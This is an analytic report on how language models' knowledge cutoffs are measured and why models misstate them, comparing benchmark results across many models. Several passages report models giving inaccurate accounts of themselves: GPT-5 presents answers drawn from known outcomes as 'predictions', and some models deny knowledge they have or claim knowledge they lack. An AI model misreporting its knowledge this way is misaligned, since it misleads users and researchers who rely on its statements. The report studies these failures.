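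Hard questions explain the shared date better than they explain the lower scores that follow it. DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 1.16 for 2021, 1.15 for 2022 and 1.16 for 2023, so questions about 2023 were not harder overall. But Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 1.31 for 2022 to 1.03 for 2023, and Llama 3.3 fell from 1.38 to 0.46. Llama 3.3 has a reported cutoff of December 2023, so it was probably running out of data, and there had been less time for web pages to repeat that year's events. When a model's scores decline for any such reason, PELT has to place the step somewhere, and a step at the start of a run of hard questions fits the scores well.

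A particular model may still have been trained in separate stages. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell to 0.54 for April 2024 and then rose to 1.21 for November 2024, about as high as before the first drop. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-3 show no such rise, so the questions are unlikely to be the cause. Adding recent text late in training would fit the pattern, but February 2023 is still a poor estimate of when any earlier stage ended.

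### How refusals hide knowledge

A model may decline a question because it lacks the knowledge to answer, or because its developer trained it to decline questions about anything after a certain date. Many of the benchmark's questions include the event's date, so a model can apply such a rule from the date alone. Either kind of refusal lowers its score.

The published refusal rates allow a rough correction. If a refusal earns 0 points, as the scale implies, dividing a period's average score by the share of questions the model attempted gives its average score per attempt. For Claude Sonnet 4, this is 1.25 / 0.713 = 1.75 before February 2023 and 0.93 / 0.532 = 1.75 between then and December 2024. Its answers were equally good on average in both periods, so the first drop in its score came entirely from extra refusals. In contrast, GPT-OSS-120B's score per attempt fell from 0.77 to 0.28, so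 it kept answering and was wrong more often.

Claude Sonnet 4 may have known less about the later events and declined accordingly, or it may have withheld answers it could have given. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. They would have to make the model answer anyway.

Whether a model guesses or refuses to answer questions about events after its cutoff makes little difference to finding the final cutoff, because both bring scores close to zero and PELT detects the drop. The Polish model mentioned above, a version of Mistral Small 3.2 with further pretraining, often guessed about events after its cutoff. The original Mistral model attempted only 15 of the questions about 2025 and got all 15 wrong. The detected date is misleading only if the model starts refusing before its knowledge ends.

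GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.97 on questions about October 2023, its cutoff as reported by OpenAI, to 0.07 for November and zero for December. It refused 99% of the questions after the drop. A model's knowledge of the news tends to decline over several months, as Grok-4's did, so a drop this sharp at exactly the reported date looks more like a learned rule than the end of the training data.

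### Knowledge from after the reported cutoff

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. When they added a system prompt with the sentence "Your knowledge cutoff is November 2023" and asked again, it correctly answered that the meeting took place on 15 November 2023 in San Francisco. The official announcement of the meeting had come on 8 November, after the model's reported cutoff.

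As Paleka and colleagues point out, the example is suggestive but not conclusive. In October 2023 the press was already discussing a visit by Xi, so the model could have guessed the most likely date. A stronger test would use many unforeseeable events and compare the model's answers under several claimed cutoffs, including some later than its release.

A model could plausibly know about events after its reported cutoff, since that date may mark only the end of its dependable knowledge or of its pretraining data. Paleka and colleagues note that the examples of user preferences developers collect later can contain a little recent news. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasts, likewise treats a disclosed cutoff as a working basis for a test, but not as a guarantee that the model knows nothing later.

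Past events are a poor test of forecasting if the model remembers the outcomes. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that none of the prompts telling a model to ignore what it knows restored its earlier state of knowledge. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length were worse at simulating ignorance, even though they were better forecasters.

Paleka and colleagues treat a model's release date as a strict upper bound on its knowledge, because a model whose weights do not change after release can't have learned about later events. Developers can still add newer information in text supplied at the time of use. In 2025, for example, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues also suggest leaving a few months between the reported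 cutoff and the first test question. As developers release models sooner after their cutoffs, this buffer becomes equivalent to waiting for the release date.

### An audit of newer models

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured effective cutoffs as part of an audit of hindsight in financial decisions, which covered 15 models, including several from 2026. For example, if a trader gives a model the economic data for September 2008 and asks for predictions, the predictions might be pessimistic because the model's training data covers the crash.

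The test uses monthly snapshots of the American economy from January 2005 to June 2026, each containing only figures published by that time. The model receives each snapshot in four versions: with the date and related context, with the date alone, with every clue to the date removed, and with a false date. Jia compares how often the model predicts a fall in 11 crisis months and in 36 calm ones. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, adding the date widened the gap between the two rates by 41.6 percentage points. With false dates, the pessimism tended to match the false date rather than the data.

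To find the cutoff, Jia gives the model only a date and asks 20 times for each month which way things went afterwards. The effective cutoff is the last month for which the model recalls an outcome in more than a tenth of the samples (at least three of the 20). A recalled outcome counts whether or not it is right, so Jia also requires the model's answers for months before the cutoff to be right more often than chance. Three small Llama models failed this check. They kept giving answers for months their training data could not cover, and their hit rates of 43–50% were no better than chance.

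The other twelve models had measured cutoffs from December 2023 to October 2025.

| Model | Measured cutoff | Reported cutoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | October 2025 | January 2026 (reliable knowledge) | 3 months early |
| GPT-5.4-mini | September 2025 | August 2025 | 1 month late |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | July 2025 | No official cutoff | – |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 6 months early |
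| Kimi K2.6 | February 2025 | No official cutoff | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | December 2024 | No official cutoff | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | February 2025 | 4 months early |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2024 | January 2025 | 7 months early |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2024 | January 2025 | 8 months early |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | December 2023 | December 2023 | None |

*LLMLagBench* used news questions and found the last drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash in June 2024, the same date that the financial questions gave. This agreement may not show where the model's knowledge stops, because both methods depend on its willingness to answer. It refused 99% of the news questions after that point, and both methods would find the same date if Google had trained it to decline from mid-2024 on. For Llama 3.1, the news questions gave September 2023 and the financial ones gave December 2023, so an effective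 cutoff depends on how the questions are asked as well as on their topic.

*RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could rediscover the ideas of recent research papers. The papers had to be ones no model had seen, so the study needed a cutoff for each model. It used Jia's date of December 2024 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose developer reports no cutoff. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, it listed May 2025 and gave Jia's date only in a note. According to DeepSeek's summary of its training content, the company collected some of the data no later than about May 2025, two months before Jia's date. The two dates may be consistent, since the summary covers only some of the data and the rest could be more recent. Jia's method is also imprecise. It takes the last month above the threshold, so a few confident guesses in a single month can move the date later.

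Jia checked how much the results depend on such choices. Varying the threshold between 5% and 20% moved the estimated cutoff by at most one month for nine of the twelve models, but by up to nine months for Kimi K2.6. Doubling the number of samples for three models changed little. Making those models' answers less random moved one cutoff by four months. A two-month gap could therefore be error, but the gaps of six to eight months for GPT-5.5 and the two Gemini models are harder to explain that way.

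Using the wrong cutoff can change the conclusion of a test. Jia gave models undated snapshots and asked them to work out when the data came from. Claude Sonnet 5 identified the year for 11 of 16 snapshots that were supposed to be later than its training. Nine of the 17 months in that test period fell before its measured cutoff, so the score is weaker evidence of inference than it first appears. For the months after the cutoff, the model got three of eight right.

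For models from the second half of 2026, the available cutoff dates come mostly from the developers. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research, lists cutoffs of June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and December 2025 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It uses only papers that first became public after June 2026, and excludes 95 candidates because earlier preprints existed. These precautions would fail only if a model had data from after its reported cutoff. A model's knowledge could also end well before the reported date. If the errors in reported dates resemble those in Jia's sample, GPT-6 Astra's effective cutoff for financial questions could lie anywhere from August 2025 to May 2026.

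## Asking models for their cutoff: how accurate the answers are and why they run early

The quickest way to find a model's cutoff is to ask the model. *LLMLagBench* tested 35 models on dated news and also recorded the cutoff date each one gave when asked. Most of the answers were too early, some by almost three years.

### How far off the answers are

Developers had published a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. Six of these models' answers matched the published date, 17 were earlier, and none were later. The median answer was nine months too early, or 13 months excluding the six correct answers.

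| Model | Self-reported cutoff | Reported cutoff | Months early | Last drop in news scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | July 2024 | 34 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2021 | October 2023 | 24 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | October 2023 | November 2024 | 13 | January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | 9 | December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | July 2024 | January 2025 | 6 | June 2024 |
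| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | 0 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | December 2023 | December 2023 | 0 | September 2023 |

The 23 models come from eight developers, so they are not 23 independent cases. Four of the six correct answers came from Meta's Llama models, and the other two came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Every model from the remaining six developers (AI21, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Moonshot and xAI) gave a date that was too early.

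Several of these gaps could be a month or two larger or smaller, depending on which dates one uses, but the direction of the error stays the same. For Grok-4, the paper's table of cutoffs lists the model's answer as October 2023, while its text says November 2023. Cohere reported a cutoff of 1 July 2024 for Command A, and the model answered June 2024, which counts as early but may be only a day off. For GPT-OSS-120B, Gao and colleagues list a reported cutoff of June 2024, not July. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* dates the end of Claude Sonnet 4's training data to March 2025, which would make the model's answer 11 months early.

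The same model can give different answers. The table lists both "2021.09" and "2023" for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but its reported cutoff is June 2024. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku gave only a year, 2021, although their data ran to August 2023.

### Some answers are later than the model's knowledge

Compared with measured knowledge, most models' answers are early, but some are late. *LLMLagBench* found at least one drop in the news scores of 34 models. Of these, 21 gave a date before their last drop, three gave the same month and nine gave a later month. The remaining model answered only "2023", the year of its drop. The nine with late answers include all four Llama models. The largest gaps among the nine were for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral's Ministral 8B, which both gave a date nine months after their last drop.

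Llama 3.3 correctly gives December 2023 as its cutoff, but its scores on news questions had reached zero by October 2023. Someone who trusted the stated cutoff would wrongly expect good answers about the autumn of 2023.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap for the same model. The study tested models on American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, each tied to a month. Llama 3.3 again gave December 2023 as its cutoff, but its accuracy on these facts fell to about chance level after the second quarter of 2021. Monthly figures are harder to recall than news, so the model may still have known other facts about 2022.

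The same study has the most recent systematic answers, from four models:

| Model | Self-reported cutoff | Reported cutoff | Last quarter of measured financial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2024 | September 2024 | July–September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July 2024 | None | July–September 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | January–March 2023 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | December 2023 | December 2023 | April–June 2021 |

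GPT-5 is the only model in either study that gave a later cutoff than its developer did. Its answer, October 2024, was nearly right, since the *LLMLagBench* leaderboard lists its reported cutoff as 30 September 2024. The answers in this small sample are much better than those of 2024 and early 2025, but two of the four models had already been right in the earlier study, and a third has no reported cutoff. The leaderboard now covers Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from November 2025, but has no self-reported dates for them. For 2026 models, the evidence is mainly scattered user reports.

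The early answers have three plausible explanations. A model may infer its cutoff from its own knowledge, which is thin for the last months before the cutoff. It may repeat a date that its training text gives for an older model. Or its developer may have supplied a date, correct or not, in the prompt or in fine-tuning.

### Thin data about recent months

People keep writing about an event long after it happens. A football match in May gets newspaper reports the same week, then a mention in the season's reviews, a line in an encyclopedia and a passage in a player's memoirs. When a developer stops collecting text, events from three years ago have most of their eventual coverage, while last month's have very little. Web crawls also contain old copies of pages, which skew the data further towards the past. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a tutorial for users, describes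 model knowledge as often "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche".

A simple calculation shows how this could produce early answers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the share of all the text there will ever be about a given month that exists a months later is

s(a) = 1 − e^(−a/12).

| Months between the event and the end of the data | Share of the eventual text that exists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
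| 3 | 22% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 63% |
| 24 | 86% |
| 36 | 95% |

Suppose a model reports its cutoff as the point where coverage falls to half of its eventual level. Setting s(a) to 1/2 gives e^(−a/12) = 1/2, so a = 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3 months. The invented model from the beginning of this report, whose pretraining data ends on 31 March 2025, would then report a cutoff in July 2024. That is about eight months too early, even though the model's estimate of its own coverage is correct.

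A model could use the curve to correct the error. If it detected that coverage falls to half in July 2024, it would add 8.3 months and estimate a cutoff at the end of March 2025. In general, it should add −12 × ln(1 − c) months to the date when coverage falls to a share c, which is 3.5 months for a quarter and 16.6 months for three quarters. The model would need estimates of how quickly text accumulates and how much a typical month eventually receives. It could learn both, at least roughly, from its training text, since people have written about publication delays and about earlier models that underestimated their cutoffs.

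The 12 in the formula is invented, and real accumulation differs by subject. The monthly scores on the *LLMLagBench* leaderboard give some idea of how quickly knowledge of the news fades in practice:

| Model | Average score for 2023 | Scores in the months of decline | First month below half the 2023 average | Reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.76 | July 2024: 0.91; August: 0.89; September: 0.51; October: 0.36 | September 2024 | September 2024 |
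| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.80 | November 2024: 1.57; December: 0.63; January 2025: 0.14 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.38 | January 2025: 1.09; February: 0.62; March: 0.21 | February 2025 | August 2025 |

If these models gave as their cutoff the month when their news scores fall below half, GPT-5 would be right, Gemini 3 Pro would be a month early and Claude Opus 4.5 would be six months early. So sparse data can plausibly explain an error of a few months, and the size of the error should vary between models. But the scores are only an indirect measure of the amount of text. A strong model may learn a fact from a handful of articles, so its scores can stay high even for months with little text. Refusals also lower the scores.

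Thin data could explain why Kimi K2 gave a cutoff three months too early, Gemini 2.5 Flash six months and Claude Sonnet 4 nine months. Gemini 2.5 Flash named July 2024, the first month for which it scored zero. Claude Sonnet 4 named April 2024, the month of the temporary dip in its scores. That may be a coincidence, and the date has another possible source.

The largest errors need a different explanation. On the illustrative curve, 94% of the eventual text about a month exists 34 months later, so sparse data cannot explain why GPT-OSS-120B named September 2021. Consistent with this, the model scored slightly higher on news from 2022 (0.79) than on news from 2021 (0.75). Sparse data doesn't explain Grok-4's answer either. It named October 2023, but its score for October 2024 was 1.71, about as high as for any earlier period, so its coverage had not thinned in the year after its supposed cutoff.

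Thin data also can't explain why models with nearly the same knowledge give different dates. Mistral Medium 3 gave December 2023 and Mistral Medium 3.1 gave November 2024, although the last drop in both models' scores came in July 2024 and their monthly averages are similar. Three DeepSeek models also had their last drop in July 2024, but V3 gave September 2023, V3.1 gave October 2023 and R1 gave July 2024. If the answers depended only on the models' knowledge, they should have been close together. R1's answer matches its measured knowledge. R1 was trained to reason at length before answering, so it might have worked out the date, but the answer might equally have come from a fine-tuning example.

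### Dates copied from older models

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many articles, forum posts and pasted conversations online gave September 2021 as its cutoff. A later model trained on thousands of these may complete "my knowledge cutoff is" with the same date. Because those texts describe ChatGPT, the later model would give the same answer even if its own training data ended a year later.

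The answers cluster as one would expect if models copied them. In *LLMLagBench*, five models named September 2021, the true cutoff of GPT-3.5 and of the early GPT-4 that Ngo and colleagues tested. Besides GPT-3.5, these were the two GPT-OSS models, OpenChat 3.5 and, in one of its two answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Another six models named October 2023, the cutoff of GPT-4o. Besides GPT-4o, these were Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.1, Ministral 8B, Grok-3 and Grok-4.

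Nine models therefore gave the cutoff of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o although their own reported cutoff was different or they had none. None of the nine had its last drop in news scores in the month it gave. All nine were released after the model whose cutoff they gave, so their training data could have included that date. The answers span about four years, so it is unlikely that all nine matches are coincidences, though a few probably are.

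GPT-OSS-120B, which gives its cutoff as September 2021, is the best example. Pęzik and colleagues offer two readings of this answer: either OpenAI trained the model to be very cautious about what it claims to know, or the model is bad at assessing its own knowledge. The first reading is hard to reconcile with the model's behaviour. A model trained to treat September 2021 as the limit of its knowledge should decline questions about 2022, but GPT-OSS-120B refused only 5.9% of questions about the period from January 2021 to September 2023. It gives the date when asked for its cutoff but doesn't otherwise act on it, as one would expect if the date were a memorised phrase.

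Copying another model's cutoff from training text explains why the answers are early and never late. Text can mention a model's cutoff only once that model exists, and by then the cutoff has passed. Any cutoff date copied from the training data must therefore be earlier than the new model's own cutoff. For example, GPT-4o was released in 2024 with a cutoff of October 2023, so a model trained on data up to the end of 2024 that copies this date will be more than a year early. Thin data also makes answers early, so the direction of the errors is little help in identifying their cause.

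The size of the errors is more informative. A model that copies another model's cutoff date is wrong by the gap between their cutoffs, which can be years. Copied dates should also move forward in jumps, as people write about newer models instead of older ones. The move from September 2021 to October 2023 is some sign of this, but the older date persisted as late as GPT-OSS-120B, which came out in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT.

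A model could also copy its predecessor's cutoff date. Claude Sonnet 4 answered April 2024, which was the reported cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This answer is consistent with both copying and the dip in the model's knowledge, and the published results don't show which explanation is right.

A model can copy an older model's cutoff during fine-tuning as well as pretraining. If the older model wrote the fine-tuning examples and nobody removed its statements about itself, the new model is trained to give the wrong cutoff. That would affect its answers more directly than the same statement on a web page in the pretraining data. Someone who sees only the model's answers can't tell which stage caused the error.

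### Dates that the developer supplies

The Llama answers look like dates that Meta supplied. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 both gave December 2023, the cutoff Meta reports, although the smaller model's last drop in news scores came six months before the larger one's. If the models had estimated the date from their own knowledge, their answers would probably have differed. GPT-4o also gave its exact reported cutoff, and its refusals suggest that it too had learned the date.

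Google's two Gemma 3 models also gave the same cutoff date, 9 November 2023, which is nine months before their reported cutoff. Their last drops in news scores were four months apart, and patchy knowledge of the news isn't enough to infer a cutoff to the exact day. The date must have come from text the two models had in common, whether or not Google put it there.

A cutoff date supplied in the system prompt can be wrong because someone forgot to update it. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024 and cited its system prompt as the source. That is 14 months earlier than the date in OpenAI's documentation, 31 August 2025. According to dmarkin, the platform adds this prompt, along with the current date, to every request, even when developers write their own system prompt. Another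 participant reproduced the fault and promised to raise it with the team.

The wrong cutoff date apparently also made GPT-5.4 less likely to use its later knowledge. dmarkin found that the model declined to "state reliably" facts from after June 2024, but another user in the same discussion obtained news from as late as June 2025 without web search.

The evidence for this case is informal. It rests mostly on what the model output when asked about its own prompt, and a model can make up the contents of a prompt. But several people got the same date, June 2024, which was the cutoff of GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026). Gao and colleagues give the same date for GPT-OSS-120B. Someone may have reused an old prompt without changing the date.

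This case also complicates studies that rely on asking a model for its cutoff. If a platform inserts a cutoff date before every question, a researcher who asks for the cutoff may be testing whether the model can read it back. Qian and colleagues used GPT-5 through an online service, so they could not rule this out, and the accuracy of its answer may not be evidence of what it learned in training.

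Training text can have a similar effect to a prompt. The LessWrong post *to what extent is qwen3 32b predicting its persona* describes training Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on facts set in 2025 and on the claim that Qwen's cutoff is in 2024. The model then declined to answer questions, citing its cutoff, more often when the system prompt called it Qwen than when it called it Claude. The weights, and so the facts the model had learned, were the same in both conditions. The difference came from the name Qwen, which the training documents had linked to a 2024 cutoff.

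This result suggests how copying might work. If a model's training text links "ChatGPT" to September 2021, and the model tends to answer as if it were ChatGPT, it may give that date as its own. A developer who gave the model a clear identity and cutoff date should then see fewer copied dates. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* reports that the maintainers of Qwen consider self-reported cutoffs unreliable largely because they do not train their models to identify themselves.

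Published cutoff dates don't always distinguish the end of the training data from the end of reliable knowledge. The 2026 version of Anthropic's help page gives August 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data, but the June 2026 list of cutoffs gives that month as the end of the model's reliable knowledge and January 2026 as the end of its training data. A model that learned from both pages would have two dates for the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data.

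### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different if a researcher changes the model's data or its prompt:

| What the researcher does | If the model infers the date from thin data | If it copies the date | If the developer supplies the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on six more months of text | The answer moves by about six months | Little change, unless the new text discusses newer models | No change until the developer updates the date |
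| Removes or alters the date in the prompt | No change | No change | The answer changes, if the date was in the prompt |
| Removes text about other models' cutoffs | No change | The answer changes | No change |
| Compares a small and a large model trained on the same data | The answers differ where the models' knowledge differs | Similar answers | The same answer |
| Compares the model before and after fine-tuning | Similar answers | Similar answers, if the date came from pretraining | The answer changes, if the date was in the fine-tuning data |

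The prompt's effect is the easiest to test. With an open-weight model, a researcher can ask for the cutoff with no system prompt, then with the correct date in the prompt, and then with several false ones. If the answer always follows the prompt, it shows only that the model can use the date it was given. The answer it gives with no date in the prompt comes from training.

For models with open data, such as *Olmo 3*, a researcher can also search the training text for statements about cutoffs and count which dates are most common. If the model gives the most common date, it is probably copying. A stronger test would be to train two otherwise identical small models on text that ends at different times. But small models may be too weak to estimate a date from their knowledge, so a negative result would not apply to large ones.

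Rephrasing the question takes less effort and works on closed models. The question "What is your knowledge cutoff?" closely matches the wording of thousands of web pages. Asking "What is the latest month whose news you could describe in detail?" avoids that wording and directs the model towards what it knows. If the two answers differ by years, the first probably came from a stock phrase. If both are a few months early, a shortage of training data about the final months is the better explanation. A researcher would need to ask each question many times, since a single answer may not be typical, as with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

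How to correct an early answer depends on why it is early. For the 23 models with a reported cutoff, adding the median error of nine months to every answer would reduce the average error only from about twelve months to about nine. (These figures take "2021" to mean December 2021, and use the earlier date where a model or its developer gave two.) The change would also make all six correct answers nine months late and leave GPT-OSS-120B more than two years early. Adding months makes sense for a model that has estimated its cutoff from what it remembers, because thin data on the most recent months makes the estimate too early. A model that is repeating GPT-3.5's cutoff needs to discard that date and start again, and one that has the right date from its developer should keep it.

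## Do models recognise which dated facts they know?

A model can state its cutoff correctly and still misjudge which facts from before that date it knows. Its training data covers some months and subjects well and others hardly at all, so the cutoff doesn't reliably show whether it knows a particular fact. Qian and colleagues built the FinDendro benchmark to compare, fact by fact, what models know with what they claim to know. They wanted to find out whether investors could rely on those claims when testing a model's forecasts on past prices. An investor might test only on prices the model claims not to know, which works only if those claims are accurate.

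### One fact, four prompts

FinDendro has 2,226 dated facts from January 1999 to September 2026. These are 1,353 monthly economic figures such as inflation and mortgage rates, 540 month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is the value published at the time, even if it was later revised. Models choose an answer from a list, without web search. For example, American consumer prices rose by 3.0% in the year to June 2023, and the options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.

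| Prompt | What the model reads | What it can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What was inflation in June 2023? | One of the four figures |
| Recall | The same question, with a request to recall the figure from memory | Each figure twice: as a known value, or as a best guess |
| Predict | A request to predict inflation in June 2023 | Each figure twice: as an outcome already known, or as a prediction |
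| Dated prediction | The same request, with an instruction to assume that today is 31 May 2023 | The same eight options as for Predict |

The model receives each prompt separately, with the options shuffled. Qian and colleagues compare knowledge with claims by taking the answer from the Value prompt and the claim from the Recall prompt.

A model could score well here without remembering anything. Many of the figures barely move in a month, and repeating the previous month's value would give the right option for 47% of the economic figures and share prices. Qian and colleagues leave these out of the accuracy score, which leaves 1,007. The June 2023 figure stays in, because inflation in May was 4.0% and the nearest option, 3.4%, is wrong. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so for its decisions they average the accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged months. A model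 that always answers "unchanged" then scores one third. Random guessing on the 1,340 controlled facts gives

(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27.

These controls don't stop a model from extrapolating a longer trend, which may be why GPT-5 still got 33% right after its knowledge ended.

### Claims against answers

GPT-5 answers 76% of the controlled facts correctly. It claims to know 38% of all 2,226 facts, and Qian and colleagues' other results imply that it claims to know about 45% of the controlled ones. The true gap is smaller than the one between 76% and 45%, because some of its correct answers are lucky guesses. A model that knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest at random scores k + 0.27 × (1 − k), so a score of 76% corresponds to knowing about 67%.

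| Model | Correct answers | Share known, allowing for luck | Claimed, all facts | Claimed, controlled facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 38% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 28% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 20% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 43% | 22% | 48% | 52% |

After a correction for lucky guesses, GPT-5 still claims to know far fewer facts than it seems to know. The shortfall nearly disappears for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o, while Llama 3.3 claims more than twice what it seems to know. Two small Qwen models claim to know about 70% of all facts, with accuracy of 36–37%. The correction is rough because it treats knowledge as all or nothing, when a model may know only enough to rule out two of the four options.

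A model can claim to know the right number of facts but be wrong about which ones it knows. DeepSeek-V3.2 comes close to this, answering correctly on 65% of the facts it claims to know and 48% of those it says it doesn't know.

| Model | Accuracy on claimed facts | Accuracy on disclaimed facts | Gap within periods | Disclaimed facts, inside knowledge window | Disclaimed facts, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
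| GPT-5 | 95% | 61% | 18 points | 75% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 48% | 8 points | 53% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 34% | 39 points | 37% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 58% | 29% | 28 points | 31% | 27% |

A model could produce a gap between claimed and disclaimed facts by disclaiming everything after its cutoff. Qian and colleagues therefore also compare facts from the same period, using five-year blocks before 2021 and half-years from then on. GPT-5's gap shrinks from 34 points to 18, so about half of it reflects the date of the fact. The remaining gap is well above zero for all four models, so their claims contain some information beyond the date.

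Models may judge what they know by the kind of fact more than by the individual fact. GPT-5 gets 59% of share prices right but claims to know only 5% of them, while for Federal Reserve decisions the share it claims to know roughly matches the share it gets right. It could produce this pattern by applying a general rule that nobody remembers closing prices, and comparing facts from the same period does not rule this out.

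For the investor, how far to trust a disclaimer depends on the model. GPT-4o's disclaimers are fairly dependable, since its accuracy on disclaimed facts is about the same before and after its knowledge ends. GPT-5 disclaims 46% of the facts inside its knowledge window, about 510, but its best guesses are right for 75% of those. Even if it could get a third of the facts it doesn't remember right, it must know roughly 320 of the facts it disclaims. For example, it chose "I do not know" for Intel's January 2021 stock price, but its best guess of $55.51 was correct to the cent.

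### Where the claims stop

The knowledge boundary is the last quarter in which a model's accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above a threshold halfway between chance and its earlier level:

T = C + ½ × (B − C),

where C is 0.27 and B is the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. If an invented model has B = 0.67, its threshold is 0.47. Suppose it scores 0.64, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.30 in four successive quarters. The two-quarter averages are 0.60, 0.49 and 0.36, so its knowledge ends in the third quarter.

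The claim boundary is the last quarter in which the model claims to know facts at more than half its 2015–2020 rate. For example, if a model claims to know 50% of facts from 2015–2020, its boundary is the last quarter in which it claims to know more than 25%. It may still claim to know some facts from after the boundary.

| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Self-reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
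| GPT-5 | July–September 2024 | July–September 2024 | October 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July–September 2024 | October–December 2024 | July 2024 |
| GPT-4o | January–March 2023 | April–June 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | April–June 2021 | January–March 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama 3.3 kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about chance. It still knew news from those quarters, so it may mistake familiarity with a period for knowledge of that period's figures. Llama's gap between losing accuracy and ceasing to claim knowledge stays at six or seven quarters when Qian and colleagues lower the thresholds from a half to a third. GPT-4o's gap is less certain because the same change widens it from one quarter to six.

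Models don't simply claim knowledge up to their stated cutoffs. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o largely stop claiming it months before theirs, while DeepSeek-V3.2 continues for months after its own.

### Answering as if it were the past

Researchers who test forecasts on past events often tell the model to answer as of an earlier date. FinDendro uses a dated prompt to test whether this instruction makes a model set aside its later knowledge. On 31 May 2023, the latest published inflation figure was April's 4.9%, and a forecaster would have had little basis for choosing 3.0% for June over 3.4%. A model that followed the instruction should therefore be less accurate.

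| Model | Claims of prior knowledge, without and with a past date | Accuracy, without and with a past date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |

GPT-5 almost stopped claiming prior knowledge, but its answers remained as accurate as before. The drop in claims is proper compliance, since nobody in May 2023 knew June's inflation. However, its "predictions" still drew on knowledge of the outcome. Inside its knowledge window, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions and got 82% of those right, compared with 39% accuracy for facts after the window.

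Other studies find that giving a model a past date works better when the question is directly about the later event. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 to adopt earlier cutoffs. On questions such as who was president at the cutoff, the models switched to the older answer 82.5% of the time on average. On words whose meaning had changed, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010, they succeeded 70.0% of the time. They succeeded only 19.2% of the time when the later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model given a 2018 cutoff should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

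In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models write two sentences before answering, one restating their assumed cutoff and one recalling relevant facts with their years. By a strict measure, this raised success on indirect questions from 39% to 59% for Llama 3.3 and from 51% to 66% for GPT-4o. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step instead cut its success to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up events after the cutoff.

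They also asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with assumed cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. They included only events that the model could date correctly. Average success rose from 72% to 90%, so the model still failed one time in ten on events it knew. The gain is hard to interpret because the correct answer was always "No", so a prompt that merely made the model more inclined to answer "No" would also have raised the score.

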